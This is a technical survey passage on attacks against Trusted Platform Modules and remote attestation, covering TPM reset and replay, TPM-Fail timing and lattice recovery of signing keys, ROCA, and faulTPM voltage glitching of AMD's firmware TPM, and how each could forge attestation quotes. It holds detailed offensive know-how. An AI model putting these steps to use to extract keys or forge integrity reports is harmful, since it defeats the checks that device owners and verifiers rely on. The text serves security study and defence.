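Werling and colleagues estimate that the equipment costs $0 to $5, for jumper cables. They consider the attack easier than reading the bus, because the attacker has to reach only one reset or power line instead of attaching a probe to every signal. Someone still has to find that line on each model. They report that the attack also worked on Linux disk encryption in their tests, but each Linux user chooses which PCRs to check, so the attacker has to adapt the replay to the target.

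### Defences against reset and replay

Encrypting the bus traffic stops eavesdropping but not this attack, because the attacker's own operating system can open an encrypted session with the TPM after the reset and receive the key. Recent Linux kernels derive their session secrets from a seed that changes whenever the TPM resets, so a session opened before a reset fails afterwards. That failure could reveal the reset on a machine running a trusted kernel, but here the attacker supplies the kernel and can turn the feature off.

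A firmware password can stop a thief from starting the computer from a USB stick. Werling and colleagues consider this weak protection because many computers store the password among settings that someone who opens the case can erase, and firmware flaws can let an attacker run code before the password prompt appears.

Another idea is to hide the PCR values and the event log from the operating system, so that an attacker doesn't know what to replay. In their December 2025 conference slides, the researchers rate this as "effective but breaks spec", but in their paper they are more sceptical and describe it as friction. An attacker might still capture the measurements from the bus or work them out. Hiding them would also disrupt legitimate software, which reads the registers to check the computer's health and prepare updates. It would disrupt remote attestation too, since the verifier needs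 the log.

Kauer proposed starting the measurements with an instruction found in newer AMD and Intel processors. The instruction loads a small program and sends it to the TPM, which records its hash in PCR 17, before running it. An ordinary reset fills PCR 17 with ones, and only special signals from the processor set it to zero, so software that has only reset the TPM cannot reproduce the right value. With this arrangement, called a dynamic root of trust, a verifier also no longer has to trust the boot loader or most of the firmware.

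Sparks objected that someone with access to the bus could imitate the processor's signals. He built a prototype board to test this but ran out of time to get it working. Han and colleagues instead found a weakness in tboot, a program that starts Linux in this way on Intel processors. Tboot left some of its own data unmeasured. They altered that data before the computer slept, which made tboot record clean measurements when it woke. The attack worked on four combinations of computer and TPM, two with TPM 1.2 and two with TPM 2.0. The tboot project accepted their fix.

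A motherboard can also connect the TPM's reset line to the computer's, so that resetting the TPM restarts the computer and removes the attacker's software from memory. Werling and colleagues note that some designs may do this, though neither of the two they examined did. This might not be enough if the attacker can still interrupt the TPM's power, as the researchers did on the desktop. For new designs, they recommend building the TPM into the processor or chipset, where nobody can reach its reset line, although integrated TPMs have their own weaknesses.

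For existing computers, they recommend BitLocker's TPM-plus-PIN setting, because no replay can supply the PIN.

### What a reset does to a quote

A PIN protects the disk from a thief who does not know it, but it does not protect a remote verifier from a dishonest owner, who knows every PIN and password on the machine. After a reset and replay, the owner can request a quote from the TPM, which will sign the false PCR values with its genuine attestation key. The owner does not need to steal the key, and it still works after the reset because a TPM's permanent secrets survive a loss of power.

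If the owner sent the quote with the event log of a clean boot, all the verifier's checks would succeed, as they do with an interposer.

Researchers have demonstrated most of this sequence, but none of the studies here reports a verifier accepting a quote forged by a reset.

| Source | TPMs tested | Means of reset | Result shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauer, 2007 | Version 1.1 | Software, through a control register | PCRs at default values |
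| Kauer, 2007 | TPMs on plug-in boards | Reset line | PCRs at default values |
| Sparks, 2007 | Version 1.1 | Reset line | TPM accepted new measurements |
| Han and colleagues, 2018 | Version 2.0, six set-ups | Sleep | Clean PCR values on five |
| Han and colleagues, 2020 | Discrete and Intel firmware TPMs | Sleep | BitLocker key released |
| *TPM GPIO fail*, 2024 | Discrete TPM on an Intel platform | Software, through a chipset pin | PCRs cleared |
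| Werling and colleagues, 2025 | Version 2.0, two machines | Reset line or power | BitLocker key released |

The TPM builds a quote from the same registers it checks before unsealing a secret, so values that release a disk key will also appear in a signed quote. Kauer concluded this about the version 1.1 chip, writing that a remote party would have no opportunity to see the difference.

BitLocker checked only two registers in the 2025 experiment. A verifier usually asks for more, including PCR 0, which covers the main firmware. The extra registers make the replay longer but no harder in principle. Han and colleagues restored the registers for the firmware, boot loader and kernel in 2018, and an owner can save a complete log from any earlier clean start.

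A quote includes a count of the TPM's resets. An ordinary restart also raises this count, so the count reveals the attack only if the verifier knows from another source how often the whole computer has restarted.

Firmware updates are also hard to confirm remotely. Suppose a verifier requires a version that fixes the sleep flaw. The owner of a computer still running the old version could reset its TPM and replay the new version's measurements, copied from an updated computer of the same model. The quote would then falsely show that the fix is installed.

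Kauer acknowledged that the Trusted Computing Group does not claim to protect against hardware attacks. That limit may be acceptable for a company that wants to detect malware on its own computers, if their firmware blocks the software resets. It matters much more in the other case he raised, digital rights management, where the verifier distrusts the owner, who has unlimited time alone with the machine.

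## TPM-Fail: recovering signing keys by timing signatures

An owner who resets a TPM and replays a clean log still needs the TPM to sign every false quote, but someone who copies out its attestation key can sign them without it. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) recovered signing keys from two widely used TPMs, Intel's firmware TPM and a discrete chip from STMicroelectronics, by measuring how long each signature took. They did not open any cases or attach any probes, and in one experiment the attacker was a client elsewhere on the network.

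### One known nonce gives away the key

Most of the experiments used ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. The signer has a private key d, a large secret number that stays the same, and publishes a matching public key. For each signature, the signer also picks a nonce k, a secret number to be used only once. The signature is a pair of numbers, r and s. To get r, the signer multiplies a fixed public point on the curve by k and keeps one coordinate of the result. The other number is:

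`s = k^-1 (H(m) + d r) mod n`

Here H(m) is the hash of the message and n is a fixed public number, 256 bits long on the curve tested. "Mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n. k^-1 is the inverse of k, the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k and divided by n.

Anyone who receives a signed quote knows everything in this equation except k and d. With two unknowns, the equation reveals neither, but someone who learns k can solve it for the private key:

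`d = r^-1 (s k - H(m)) mod n`

As a small example, suppose n is 101, the private key d is 37, the message hash H(m) is 20, the nonce is 5, and the curve calculation gives an r of 14. Then H(m) + d r is 20 + 37 × 14 = 538, which leaves a remainder of 33 when divided by 101. The inverse of 5 modulo 101 is 81, because 5 × 81 = 405 leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying 81 by 33 gives 2673, which leaves a remainder of 47, so the signature is the pair (14, 47).

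An attacker who knows that the nonce was 5 multiplies it by 47 to get 235, which is 33 modulo 101, and subtracts the hash to get 13. Multiplying 13 by 65, the inverse of 14, gives 845, which is 37 modulo 101, and 37 is the private key. A computer can do the same calculation easily with 256-bit numbers.

### How the signing time revealed short nonces

The signing time of both TPMs revealed only roughly how many zeros the nonce began with in binary. Signing multiplies a curve point by the 256-bit nonce, working through the nonce's bits from the most significant end. Leading zeros contribute nothing to the result, and the code in both TPMs apparently skipped them, so smaller nonces, which have more leading zeros, took less time.

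Intel's firmware TPM skipped zeros in a nonce in groups of four. Moghimi and colleagues could not read its code, but when they timed 40,000 signatures on a desktop computer, the results fell into separate peaks. The largest and slowest peak, at about 482 million cycles of the main processor, came from nonces with no group to skip. Smaller peaks at about 478, 474 and 470 million cycles matched nonces with one, two and three groups of zeros. Each skipped group saved about a millisecond out of roughly 130.

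The STMicroelectronics chip skipped zeros one bit at a time, and each skipped bit saved about 200,000 of some 87 million cycles. Its timings formed a gradual slope instead of separate peaks, which made the useful signatures harder to pick out.

TPMs are slow, which makes these timing differences easy to measure. Intel's TPM used a microcontroller running at about 32 MHz, while the processor timing it counted billions of cycles a second. For the most precise measurements, the researchers changed the Linux driver to check continuously for the TPM's reply.

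The researchers first loaded known keys into the TPMs so that they could calculate the nonce behind every signature and compare it with the signing time. They then confirmed that the attack also recovered keys that the TPMs had generated internally and never revealed.

### Turning short nonces into a key

Nonces are random, so one in 16 begins with at least four zero bits and one in 256 with at least eight. A nonce with four known zero bits still has 252 unknown bits, far too many to guess. But each such nonce rules out most possible values of d, and a few dozen together leave only one.

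The small example shows how. Solving its signing equation for the nonce shows that k is the remainder of 97d + 52 after division by 101. Suppose that the attacker doesn't know the nonce, but can tell from the signing time that it is at most 6, or about a sixteenth of the range. A second message, with a hash of 71, has the signature 50 and 68. Its nonce is the remainder of 75d + 56, and was also quick to sign. Each possible nonce implies one private key:

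| If the nonce was | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key implied by the first signature | 38 | 63 | 88 | 12 | 37 | 62 |
| Key implied by the second signature | 6 | 72 | 37 | 2 | 68 | 33 |

Only 37 appears in both rows, so it must be the key.

At real key sizes, each row would have about 2^252 entries, too many for any computer to list. Dan Boneh and Ramarathnam Venkatesan studied the general problem in 1996 and named it the hidden number problem. The task is to find a secret number, given a series of random multipliers and the leading bits of the secret times each multiplier, modulo a prime. They proved that an efficient method based on lattices can find the secret, given enough samples. In the attack on ECDSA, the secret is d, the multipliers come from the signatures, and the attacker infers from the timing that the leading bits of each nonce are zero.

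A lattice is the set of points reachable by adding and subtracting whole copies of a few starting vectors. For the two toy signatures, the starting vectors are (97, 75) and (52, 56), which come from the formulas for the nonces, and (101, 0) and (0, 101), which account for taking remainders modulo 101. Adding 37 copies of the first vector to one copy of the second gives (3641, 2831). Subtracting 36 copies of (101, 0) and 28 copies of (0, 101) leaves (5, 3), the two nonces.

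The correct key therefore gives a point unusually close to zero, while a wrong key usually gives one with at least one large coordinate. Standard algorithms can search a lattice for points close to zero without trying every key. The real attack uses one coordinate for each signature, plus two that record how many copies of the first two vectors went into the result. The attacker reads d from one of these extra coordinates.

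The key has 256 bits, and a signature whose nonce has four known zeros supplies about four bits of information, so an attacker needs roughly 64 such signatures at minimum. Moghimi and colleagues needed 78 for a 92% chance of success. They needed 35 signatures with eight known zeros and 23 with twelve. The lattice calculation took a few seconds for the smaller sets and about a minute for the largest.

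### What the attack cost

An attacker with administrator rights on a computer with Intel's firmware TPM needed 78 usable signatures. About one signature in 16 was usable, so the attacker had to collect about 78 × 16 = 1,248. The test computer produced about 385 a minute, so this took three to four minutes. Waiting for nonces with more zeros would have been slower. With eight zeros, the attacker would need fewer usable signatures, but only one in 256 would qualify, raising the total to about 8,700 and the time to 23 minutes. With twelve zeros, the total would be about 94,000 and the time about four hours.

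A user without administrator rights gets noisier timings, because other software delays the replies. The researchers kept only the signatures they were most confident about and estimated that they needed 15,042. They said this would take 18 minutes. At the earlier rate of 385 a minute it would take 39 minutes, so the published time may be too short, but either time would be practical for an attack.

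On the STMicroelectronics chip, the researchers collected about 40,000 signatures in 80 minutes. They ran the lattice calculation on the 35 fastest, assuming each nonce began with eight zero bits.

The network attack targeted a test server running strongSwan, an open-source program for virtual private networks (VPNs), which give remote users an encrypted connection to an organisation's network. The server used a key in Intel's firmware TPM to prove its identity to each client. The attacking client started a connection, timed the reply that contained the signature, then dropped the connection and started again.

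Network delays blurred the separate timing peaks, so the researchers could identify only about one in five of the signatures whose nonces began with eight zero bits. They needed 34 of these, which meant collecting about 44,000 signatures instead of 34 × 256 = 8,704. At 139 connections a minute, this took a little over five hours. With the recovered key, an attacker could impersonate the VPN server.

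| Attacker | TPM | Signature scheme | Signatures needed | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local administrator | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Local administrator | Intel firmware TPM | ECSchnorr, through the quote command | 1,040 | 3 minutes |
| Local administrator | STMicroelectronics chip | ECDSA | About 40,000 | 80 minutes |
| Ordinary user | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
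| Client of a strongSwan VPN server | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | About 44,000 | About 5 hours |

The client and server were connected through one fast switch on the same local network. Moghimi and colleagues did not try the attack across the internet, where delays vary more, but they expected the steady connections inside a cloud provider's network to suit it. Someone who only watches the network traffic cannot carry out the attack, because the VPN encrypts the signatures.

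### Timing the quote command

The ECSchnorr experiment in TPM-Fail is the most relevant to remote attestation because it used the TPM's quote command, which makes the TPM sign its own PCR values. ECSchnorr signatures use a simpler equation, s = k + d r mod n, but they also need a secret nonce, and Intel's code leaked the nonce's leading zeros in the same way. An attestation key will not sign every message that an attacker submits, but that restriction did not prevent the leak.

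The researchers recovered the key from 65 usable quotes out of 1,040. TPM-Fail gives the collection time as a minute and a half in one place and three minutes in another. Three minutes fits better with a second run of the same experiment, in which 10,240 quotes took 27 minutes.

Anyone who can request quotes from a vulnerable TPM and time them precisely can therefore recover its attestation key. A computer's owner can request as many quotes as they like. The attack works whatever the PCR values are, because it needs only the content of each quote, its signature and how long the TPM took to produce it.

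ECSchnorr ran about 1.4 times as fast as ECDSA on Intel's TPM, which suggests that the two schemes use separate code with the same mistake. The researchers also found the leak on the curve that TPMs use for anonymous attestation (ECDAA), which lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without identifying itself. They tested that curve with ECDSA signatures and did not attack ECDAA itself.

### What the 2019 tests did not break

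Moghimi and colleagues also timed discrete TPMs from Infineon and Nuvoton. Infineon's signing times varied, but the researchers found no relation to the number of leading zeros or total ones in the nonce. Nuvoton's ECDSA took the same time regardless of the nonce.

They did not recover any RSA keys either. RSA is an older signature method that does not use a nonce, so this lattice attack doesn't apply to it. RSA signing times did vary with the private key on the Intel and Nuvoton TPMs, but the researchers judged that the variation revealed only a few bits of each key. (A more serious RSA timing flaw came to light in 2026, which a later section describes.)

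*TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) later weakened some of these reassuring results. It covers 78 TPM firmware versions from six makers and examines elliptic-curve signatures from 45 of them. One of the 45 was the Nuvoton firmware that had passed the ECDSA test in 2019. Its ECDSA was still sound, but its ECSchnorr and ECDAA signatures leaked the nonce's leading bits through timing. ECDSA also leaked on some later Nuvoton chips. Nuvoton's security advisory, *SA-002*, lists three affected firmware versions and one that fixes the problem.

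Svenda and colleagues also found a worse flaw in some older versions of Intel's firmware TPM. The last 32 bits of every ECDSA and ECSchnorr nonce were always 31 zeros followed by a one. Each signature leaked 32 bits of information without any timing measurements, and nine signatures were enough to recover the key. This matches the rough count above, since eight signatures provide 256 bits.

Intel's later firmware does not have this flaw, but the company never announced a fix. Svenda and colleagues could not tell whether Intel fixed it deliberately or removed it by accident while changing other code. Updating the firmware does not protect keys that have already signed something. If a verifier has archived nine quotes that an affected TPM signed before the update, anyone who obtains them can calculate the attestation key.

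Infineon's ECDSA code also had a leak, but in a different step and through electromagnetic emissions. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab showed that the code took a varying time to compute an inverse, such as the k^-1 in the signing equation. He recovered the private key of a YubiKey 5Ci, a login device with an Infineon chip, after holding an electromagnetic probe over the chip for a few minutes. He lists all existing Infineon TPMs as affected, although he extracted an unknown key only from the YubiKey, which is not a TPM. The attack requires physical access and expensive equipment, but these requirements would not stop an owner who wants to attack their own computer.

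Researchers continue to find such leaks outside TPMs as well. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) describes an attack on ECDSA through a power side channel.

### Certificates and patches

The STMicroelectronics chip was certified at level EAL4+ under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products, and at level 2 under FIPS 140-2, a United States government security standard. The Common Criteria requirements for TPMs explicitly include resistance to timing attacks, so an accredited laboratory had assessed the chip for this kind of weakness and missed it.

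Accounts conflict on whether the Intel TPM was certified. *TPM—Fail TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks* (2019), a notice about the discovery, says that it was, like the discrete chip. But Svenda and colleagues searched the public records of both certification schemes and found no certificate for a firmware TPM from Intel or AMD. The notice may refer to a certificate for a component of Intel's TPM. The discrete chip's certificates did not protect it from this attack, though the attacker needed about thirty times as many signatures as for the Intel TPM.

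Moghimi and colleagues wanted evaluation to continue after a chip has passed, since new attacks appear later. Roche's discovery of the Infineon flaw suggests that running the same kind of tests more often might not be enough. According to NinjaLab, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

The researchers reported the flaw to Intel on 1 February 2019. Within two weeks, Intel replied that its firmware TPM contained an outdated version of its own cryptographic library. Intel released the fix on 12 November. In an advisory published that day, *2019.2 IPU* (2019), the company rated the flaw 6.8 out of 10, or medium, and acknowledged that an attacker might exploit it over a network. The affected products include Intel's server firmware as well as the firmware in laptops and desktops. Users had to get the update from their computer's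 manufacturer.

STMicroelectronics learned of the problem in May 2019 and sent the researchers a corrected TPM, which resisted the attack when they tested it in September. This TPM belongs to the ST33 family, and the company had sold more than a billion ST33 chips, according to WPI, the university where Moghimi worked. Moghimi and colleagues advised replacing chips in use that cannot take new firmware.

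An operating system can also hide the timing differences by delaying every reply from the TPM until a fixed time has passed. This can protect against ordinary users and network clients, but not against a dishonest owner, who controls the operating system and can remove the delay. The lasting fix is to change the TPM's own code so that signing takes the same time for every nonce.

### ROCA: private keys from public keys

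Two years before TPM-Fail, *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed how to recover RSA keys generated by Infineon chips, including TPMs, without physical access or a signature. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who works out the primes can recover the private key. Infineon's library built its primes to a pattern that left far fewer possibilities to search. The weakness came from this pattern and not from a faulty random number generator, so it affected every RSA key the library generated.

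An attacker needs only the public key. The researchers estimated that breaking a 1024-bit key would cost $40 to $80 in rented computing, and a 2048-bit key, the size TPMs commonly use, $20,000 to $40,000. Breaking a 2048-bit key would take about 140 years on a single processor core, but the work is easy to split among many cores. The weakness had been present in certified devices since at least 2012, and the researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys.

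The same pattern lets a verifier identify and reject weak attestation keys with a quick test of each key's public half. No such test exists for TPM-Fail, because the leak came from using the key, and the key itself looks normal.

ROCA seems not to have affected the most valuable keys, the endorsement keys. Svenda and colleagues examined the endorsement keys of two Infineon TPMs with the faulty library, and neither had the pattern. Infineon had apparently generated them on other equipment and loaded them into the chips at the factory, because generating RSA keys on a TPM is slow. Two keys are a small sample, but if they are typical, an owner could update the TPM's firmware, generate a new attestation key and have it certified through the old endorsement key. However, someone at the factory could copy endorsement keys generated outside the chip.

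Nemec and colleagues suggested, among other fixes, using elliptic-curve keys, which Infineon's library generated correctly. This was sound advice for that flaw, but TPM-Fail later recovered elliptic-curve keys from Intel and STMicroelectronics TPMs.

### What a stolen attestation key permits

An attacker who has stolen an attestation key can forge quotes in ordinary software. For each challenge, the attacker signs the approved PCR values with the stolen key and attaches the event log of a clean boot and the key's genuine certificate. All the verifier's checks then succeed.

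The thief can also copy the key to a thousand computers without TPMs, and all of them can answer challenges at the same time. The thief even fills in the reset count, which might otherwise reveal a reset attack.

Moghimi and colleagues recovered the private keys and checked them against the matching public keys, and they do not report sending a forged quote to a verifier. But forging one requires only the signing equation, the private key and a nonce the attacker chooses.

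TPM-Fail threatens attestation keys that use a vulnerable elliptic-curve scheme. It does not expose the endorsement key in the same way, because that key does not sign by default, so the attacker has no signatures to time. It also does not directly release a disk key sealed to the PCRs, because unsealing does not involve a signature.

Updating the TPM's firmware stops the leak but doesn't change a key that someone has already copied. Forgeries made with that key work until the certificate authority revokes its certificate or the verifier stops accepting the key. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that after the ROCA flaw affected Estonia's national identity cards, the state blocked the vulnerable cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates in a state-wide programme. It could do so because it had issued the cards and a public test identified the weak keys. The verifier has no such test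 for keys stolen by timing, so it would have to replace every elliptic-curve attestation key that a TPM had used while running vulnerable firmware.

A new key helps only if the owner updates the TPM's vulnerable firmware before the TPM creates the key. A dishonest owner can leave the old firmware in place, have a new attestation key certified through the genuine endorsement key, and extract the new key in another four minutes. To prevent this, the certificate authority needs trustworthy evidence of the TPM's own firmware version before it issues the certificate. A quote signed with the suspect key cannot provide that evidence.

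## Extracting a firmware TPM's secrets by disturbing the voltage

Intel could fix its timing leak with an update because the mistake was in the TPM's program. AMD's firmware TPM has a weakness in the processor that runs the program, so an update cannot remove it. In *faulTPM*, Jacob and colleagues briefly lowered the supply voltage of three AMD processors, took control of the protected processor inside each one, and decrypted everything its TPM had stored.

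### How AMD's firmware TPM starts and keeps its secrets

The AMD Secure Processor is a small ARM core, with its own memory, inside AMD's main chip. It starts before the main cores do. Almost all of its software sits on the motherboard's flash chip, next to the PC's ordinary firmware, and anyone who opens the case can rewrite that chip. The Secure Processor therefore has to check whatever it loads:

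1. It begins with a short program in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. The ROM program reads AMD's public root key from the flash chip, hashes it and compares the result with a hash stored in the ROM. If the two differ, the start-up ends there.
3. The ROM program loads a boot loader from the flash chip and uses the root key to check its signature.
4. The boot loader prepares the system and starts the main cores. A small operating system then replaces it on the Secure Processor and runs several programs, including the TPM.

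A discrete TPM keeps its permanent state in memory inside the chip. AMD's firmware TPM has no such memory, so it writes its state to a file on an external flash chip. It encrypts each entry and adds an authentication code, so someone who copies the flash chip's contents cannot read the file, and the TPM can detect any altered entry.

The encryption and authentication keys are both derived from a 128-bit value unique to each processor. A cryptographic engine beside the Secure Processor holds this value in an area that software can use but not read. The engine first decrypts a fixed constant with the chip's value. A standard function expands the result into two numbers, and the software then mixes in the public key that verifies the TPM program's signature and the program's identifier. The chip's value is the only secret input, so anyone who learns the result of the decryption can compute both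 keys on another computer.

### Making the ROM accept a false root key

A chip calculates reliably only within its rated voltage range. A very short drop below that range can flip a bit, corrupt an instruction or make the processor skip one. Causing such errors on purpose is called voltage fault injection. Most of these errors just crash or hang the chip, so the attacker has to time the drop to hit a step where one wrong result is useful.

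In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) targeted the ROM's check of the root key. They replaced AMD's key on the flash chip with their own, then replaced the next program with one signed by their key. Normally the ROM would find that the key's hash doesn't match and stop. If the fault disrupts the comparison, the ROM accepts the key as AMD's. Later signature checks then work correctly, but because they rely on the attacker's key, they approve the attacker's software.

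The researchers could not watch the ROM program run, so they recorded the traffic to the flash chip to work out when to inject the fault. In a normal start, the Secure Processor read the root key, paused briefly and went on reading. When they changed one bit of the key, it stopped reading after the key. They inferred that the processor checked the key during the pause. They also used the traffic to time the fault and to tell within moments whether an attempt had worked.

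The processor gets its power from a voltage regulator, a separate chip on the motherboard, and sends it messages to raise or lower the voltage as conditions change. The researchers used a microcontroller costing about $30 to send false messages over the same wires, so they did not need to cut into the power supply. The first message set a voltage too low for the processor to keep working, and the second restored the normal setting before the voltage had fallen that far. The researchers adapted this method from VoltPillager, an attack on Intel processors.

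The researchers tested the attack on server processors from AMD's first three Zen generations. For each one, they had to find when to drop the voltage and for how long. An automated search produced the first success in less than six hours. After that, the microcontroller restarted the machine and tried again about every three seconds.

With the best settings, roughly one attempt in 510 succeeded on Zen 1, one in 580 on Zen 2 and one in 780 on Zen 3. The published average times to a success are 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3, while the success rates imply about 27 and 41 minutes. Both sets of figures are rough because successes were unevenly spread over time. After a failed attempt, the attacker only has to restart the machine. The researchers made nearly 487,000 attempts on the Zen 3 processor while searching for settings and testing them, and could still make more.

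The attack in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* targeted a feature that protects virtual machines on servers. In conference slides with the same title, Buhren and Jacob (2021) reported that desktop Ryzen processors were also affected, and listed AMD's firmware TPMs as "most probably compromised", though not yet tested.

### From one fault to every stored secret

*faulTPM* supplied that test two years later. After a successful fault, Jacob and colleagues ran a short program on the Secure Processor. The program used the cryptographic engine to perform the first step of the key derivation and sent the result over the flash chip's wires, where a logic analyser recorded it. They did everything else on an ordinary computer, using that result and a copy of the flash chip's contents.

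On Zen 2 and older processors, an attacker could also read the chip's secret value. The engine let software choose a key that lay partly in readable memory and partly in the protected area. The attacker chose a key with 15 of its 16 bytes known, which left only 256 possible values to try for the last byte, then moved along by one byte and repeated the process. Zen 3's engine rejects keys that straddle the boundary, but this did not stop the main attack, which needs only the result of using the secret. Software can still get that result from the engine without being able to read the secret.

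An attacker who has the decrypted state can also decrypt the sealed objects on the computer's disk, because the TPM derives the keys that protect them from a seed in its permanent state. The researchers wrote a tool that tries every 256-bit stretch of the decrypted state as the seed. The correct seed yields a key that reproduces the sealed object's authentication code, and the tool can then decrypt the object.

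This works whatever PCR values or PIN the owner chose as conditions. Under the TPM standard, the TPM checks those conditions but does not use them to encrypt the object, so an attacker who has the encryption keys can decrypt it directly without running the program that enforces the conditions.

The researchers completed the attack on a Lenovo IdeaPad laptop with a Zen 3 processor and on an ASRock desktop motherboard, which they tested with one Zen 2 and one Zen 3 processor. The equipment cost about $195, including $120 for spring-loaded probes that made soldering unnecessary. With practice, they needed two to three hours for a new device.

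Repeating the attack on the same device took about 15 minutes and required no further faults, because the chip's secret value never changes. An attacker could extract that value before a new laptop reached its owner, and would later need only to copy the contents of the flash chip, which may be possible through software alone.

### What a PIN still protects

Because the conditions for releasing a key are only rules, how much protection a PIN adds depends on how the disk encryption software uses it. Suppose the disk key is 4821 and the PIN is 7350. One program seals 4821 and sets the TPM to release it only to someone who enters the PIN. An attacker who decrypts the TPM's state can read 4821 without the PIN. Another program adds the PIN to the key and seals the last four digits of the sum, 2171. An attacker who decrypts the state then gets 2171 and still has to find the PIN to recover the key.

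When Jacob and colleagues examined the Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll, the passphrase that unlocked the disk did not include the PIN, so the PIN gave no protection once the TPM was compromised. They proposed adding the PIN to the passphrase, and the tool's maintainers soon began discussing fixes with them.

BitLocker works in the second way, with real encryption in place of the addition. In TPM-plus-PIN mode, the sealed object contains another encrypted layer, and Windows derives that layer's key by hashing the PIN about a million times. The hashing slows down guessing, but a graphics card can still test about 1,000 PINs a second, whereas an intact TPM limits the attacker to one guess every ten minutes.

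| PIN or password | Guesses assumed | After extracting the firmware TPM's state | With an intact discrete TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | About 500 | 0.5 seconds | 3.5 days |
| 10 digits | About 33,000 | 33 seconds | 7.3 months |
| 10 characters | About 2.1 million | 34 minutes | 41 years |
| 20 characters | About 69 billion | 2.1 years | 1.3 million years |

These estimates assume that people choose predictable PINs and that attackers try the likely ones first. Testing all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take ten seconds. Finding a random ten-digit PIN at the same speed could take up to about 116 days, far longer than the table's estimate, though an attacker could shorten this by using more than one graphics card.

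A long passphrase therefore still protects a BitLocker disk after the TPM has failed, but a short PIN does not. This contradicts the usual advice that a TPM makes a short PIN safe. Jacob and colleagues conclude that a reasonable passphrase without any TPM is safer than a vulnerable firmware TPM with a numeric PIN. They would like Windows to detect firmware TPMs and strongly recommend a passphrase to their owners.

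### What AMD could and could not repair

An earlier attack on AMD's firmware TPM, disclosed by Cfir Cohen in 2018, relied on a software error. An attacker could send a specially prepared command that overwrote part of the TPM program's memory and took control of the program. According to Jacob and colleagues, AMD corrected the error with firmware updates.

In 2020, Robert Buhren and Alexander Eichner found a permanent error in the ROM that apparently affects every Zen 1 and Zen+ processor. Malformed data on the flash chip makes the ROM program overwrite its own memory and run the attacker's code. The attacker only needs to write to the flash chip, which privileged software can do on some machines, and doesn't have to disturb the voltage. Jacob and colleagues used this error to extract the secret values of Zen 1 and Zen+ processors. They did not decrypt a TPM, because these older generations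 store its state in a different format, but they expected decoding the format to be routine work.

The ROM program on Zen 2 and Zen 3 has no known error of this kind and works as AMD intended until the voltage drops. A fix would still have to change the ROM or the circuits, so it can only come with new processors. Changing the constant or the formula that produces the storage keys would not help, because an attacker who controls the Secure Processor could get the new result from the engine.

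AMD responded in August 2023 with a bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, which rates the flaw high severity and lists Ryzen, Athlon and Threadripper processors from Zen 1 to Zen 3. AMD notes that the attack works only on individual machines and requires prolonged physical access, and that physical attacks are outside the threat model for these products. It believes computer makers could reduce the risk on systems that have an additional embedded security controller and recommends that they investigate, but it does not describe the method.

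For remote attestation, the threat model matters more than the severity rating, because a dishonest owner has prolonged physical access from the start.

Buhren and Krachenfels thought that encrypting the messages to the voltage regulator would not help much, because an attacker could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator into the processor would leave other ways of causing errors, such as electromagnetic pulses. They considered it more promising to detect the disturbance and shut the chip down. As an example, they pointed to an NVIDIA patent in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor each other's voltage. They cautioned that some voltage drops might cause an error without triggering a given detector. The ROM program could also repeat its important checks, so that one wrong result would not be enough for an attack to succeed.

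In 2022 Intel described digital circuits that it uses to detect fault injection in its Management Engine, the processor that runs Intel's firmware TPM. Jacob and colleagues welcomed that Intel had done this before anyone had shown a comparable attack on its TPM, but they did not test the circuits.

It is less clear what AMD has changed since Zen 3. The bulletin names no later generation, which could mean that later processors resist the attack or that nobody had reported a successful attack on them. Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) tested Zen 5 machines in *Hello Again*, but for a different weakness, which lets an attacker restore old flash contents.

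Microsoft lists Ryzen 6000 and later series among the processors that contain Pluton, a security core that runs Microsoft's software and can act as a TPM. Pluton seemed likely to make AMD's own TPM less important, but *Hello Again* reports that in July 2026 Microsoft added a notice that it was phasing out this use of Pluton on AMD processors. Those computers will use AMD's firmware TPM or a discrete one instead.

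### Copied keys and forged reports

*faulTPM* gives strong grounds to infer that an attacker could extract a TPM's endorsement key and forge a quote, although it reports neither. An attestation key is an ordinary TPM object, and the researchers' tools decrypt such objects along with any private keys inside. The endorsement key, or the seed that regenerates it, must also be available to the TPM program in some form, and Jacob and colleagues state that their attack can compromise every secret that the Secure Processor's firmware can access.

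The 2021 attack on AMD's server processors gives direct evidence from a closely related system. Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company running it cannot read it. The Secure Processor signs a report for the customer with an endorsement key unique to the chip, whereas a TPM's endorsement key does not sign reports itself. Buhren and Krachenfels extracted the endorsement keys of all three processors they attacked. As proof, they signed the title of their paper with the keys and published the signatures, which anyone can check against the public keys AMD hosts online.

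AMD had tried to limit the damage from a stolen key by tying it to the firmware version. In the newest form of SEV, the chip hashes a secret 255 − v times for firmware version v and derives the signing key from the result. Version 3 therefore gets a secret hashed 252 times, and version 5 gets one hashed 250 times. Version 5 can compute version 3's secret by hashing its own twice more, but version 3 cannot reverse those hashes to get version 5's. If an attacker exploits a flaw in version 3 and steals its key, the owner can install version 5, and customers can refuse reports signed with the old key. The real scheme repeats this for several firmware components in turn.

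The fault defeats the scheme because the version number is only a label in the firmware file's header. Once the ROM has accepted a false root key, the attacker can sign a file with any label. The researchers labelled their own program as version 255, the highest possible, and the ROM gave it the secrets at the top of the chain. They then hashed downwards to derive a valid key for every combination of firmware versions on their Zen 3 processor. A customer who requires the latest firmware could therefore receive a correctly signed report of it from a machine running different firmware.

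Buhren and Krachenfels suggested deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware's code instead of its version number. An attacker's program would then receive secrets that match no approved firmware. But every update, however minor, would change the chip's key.

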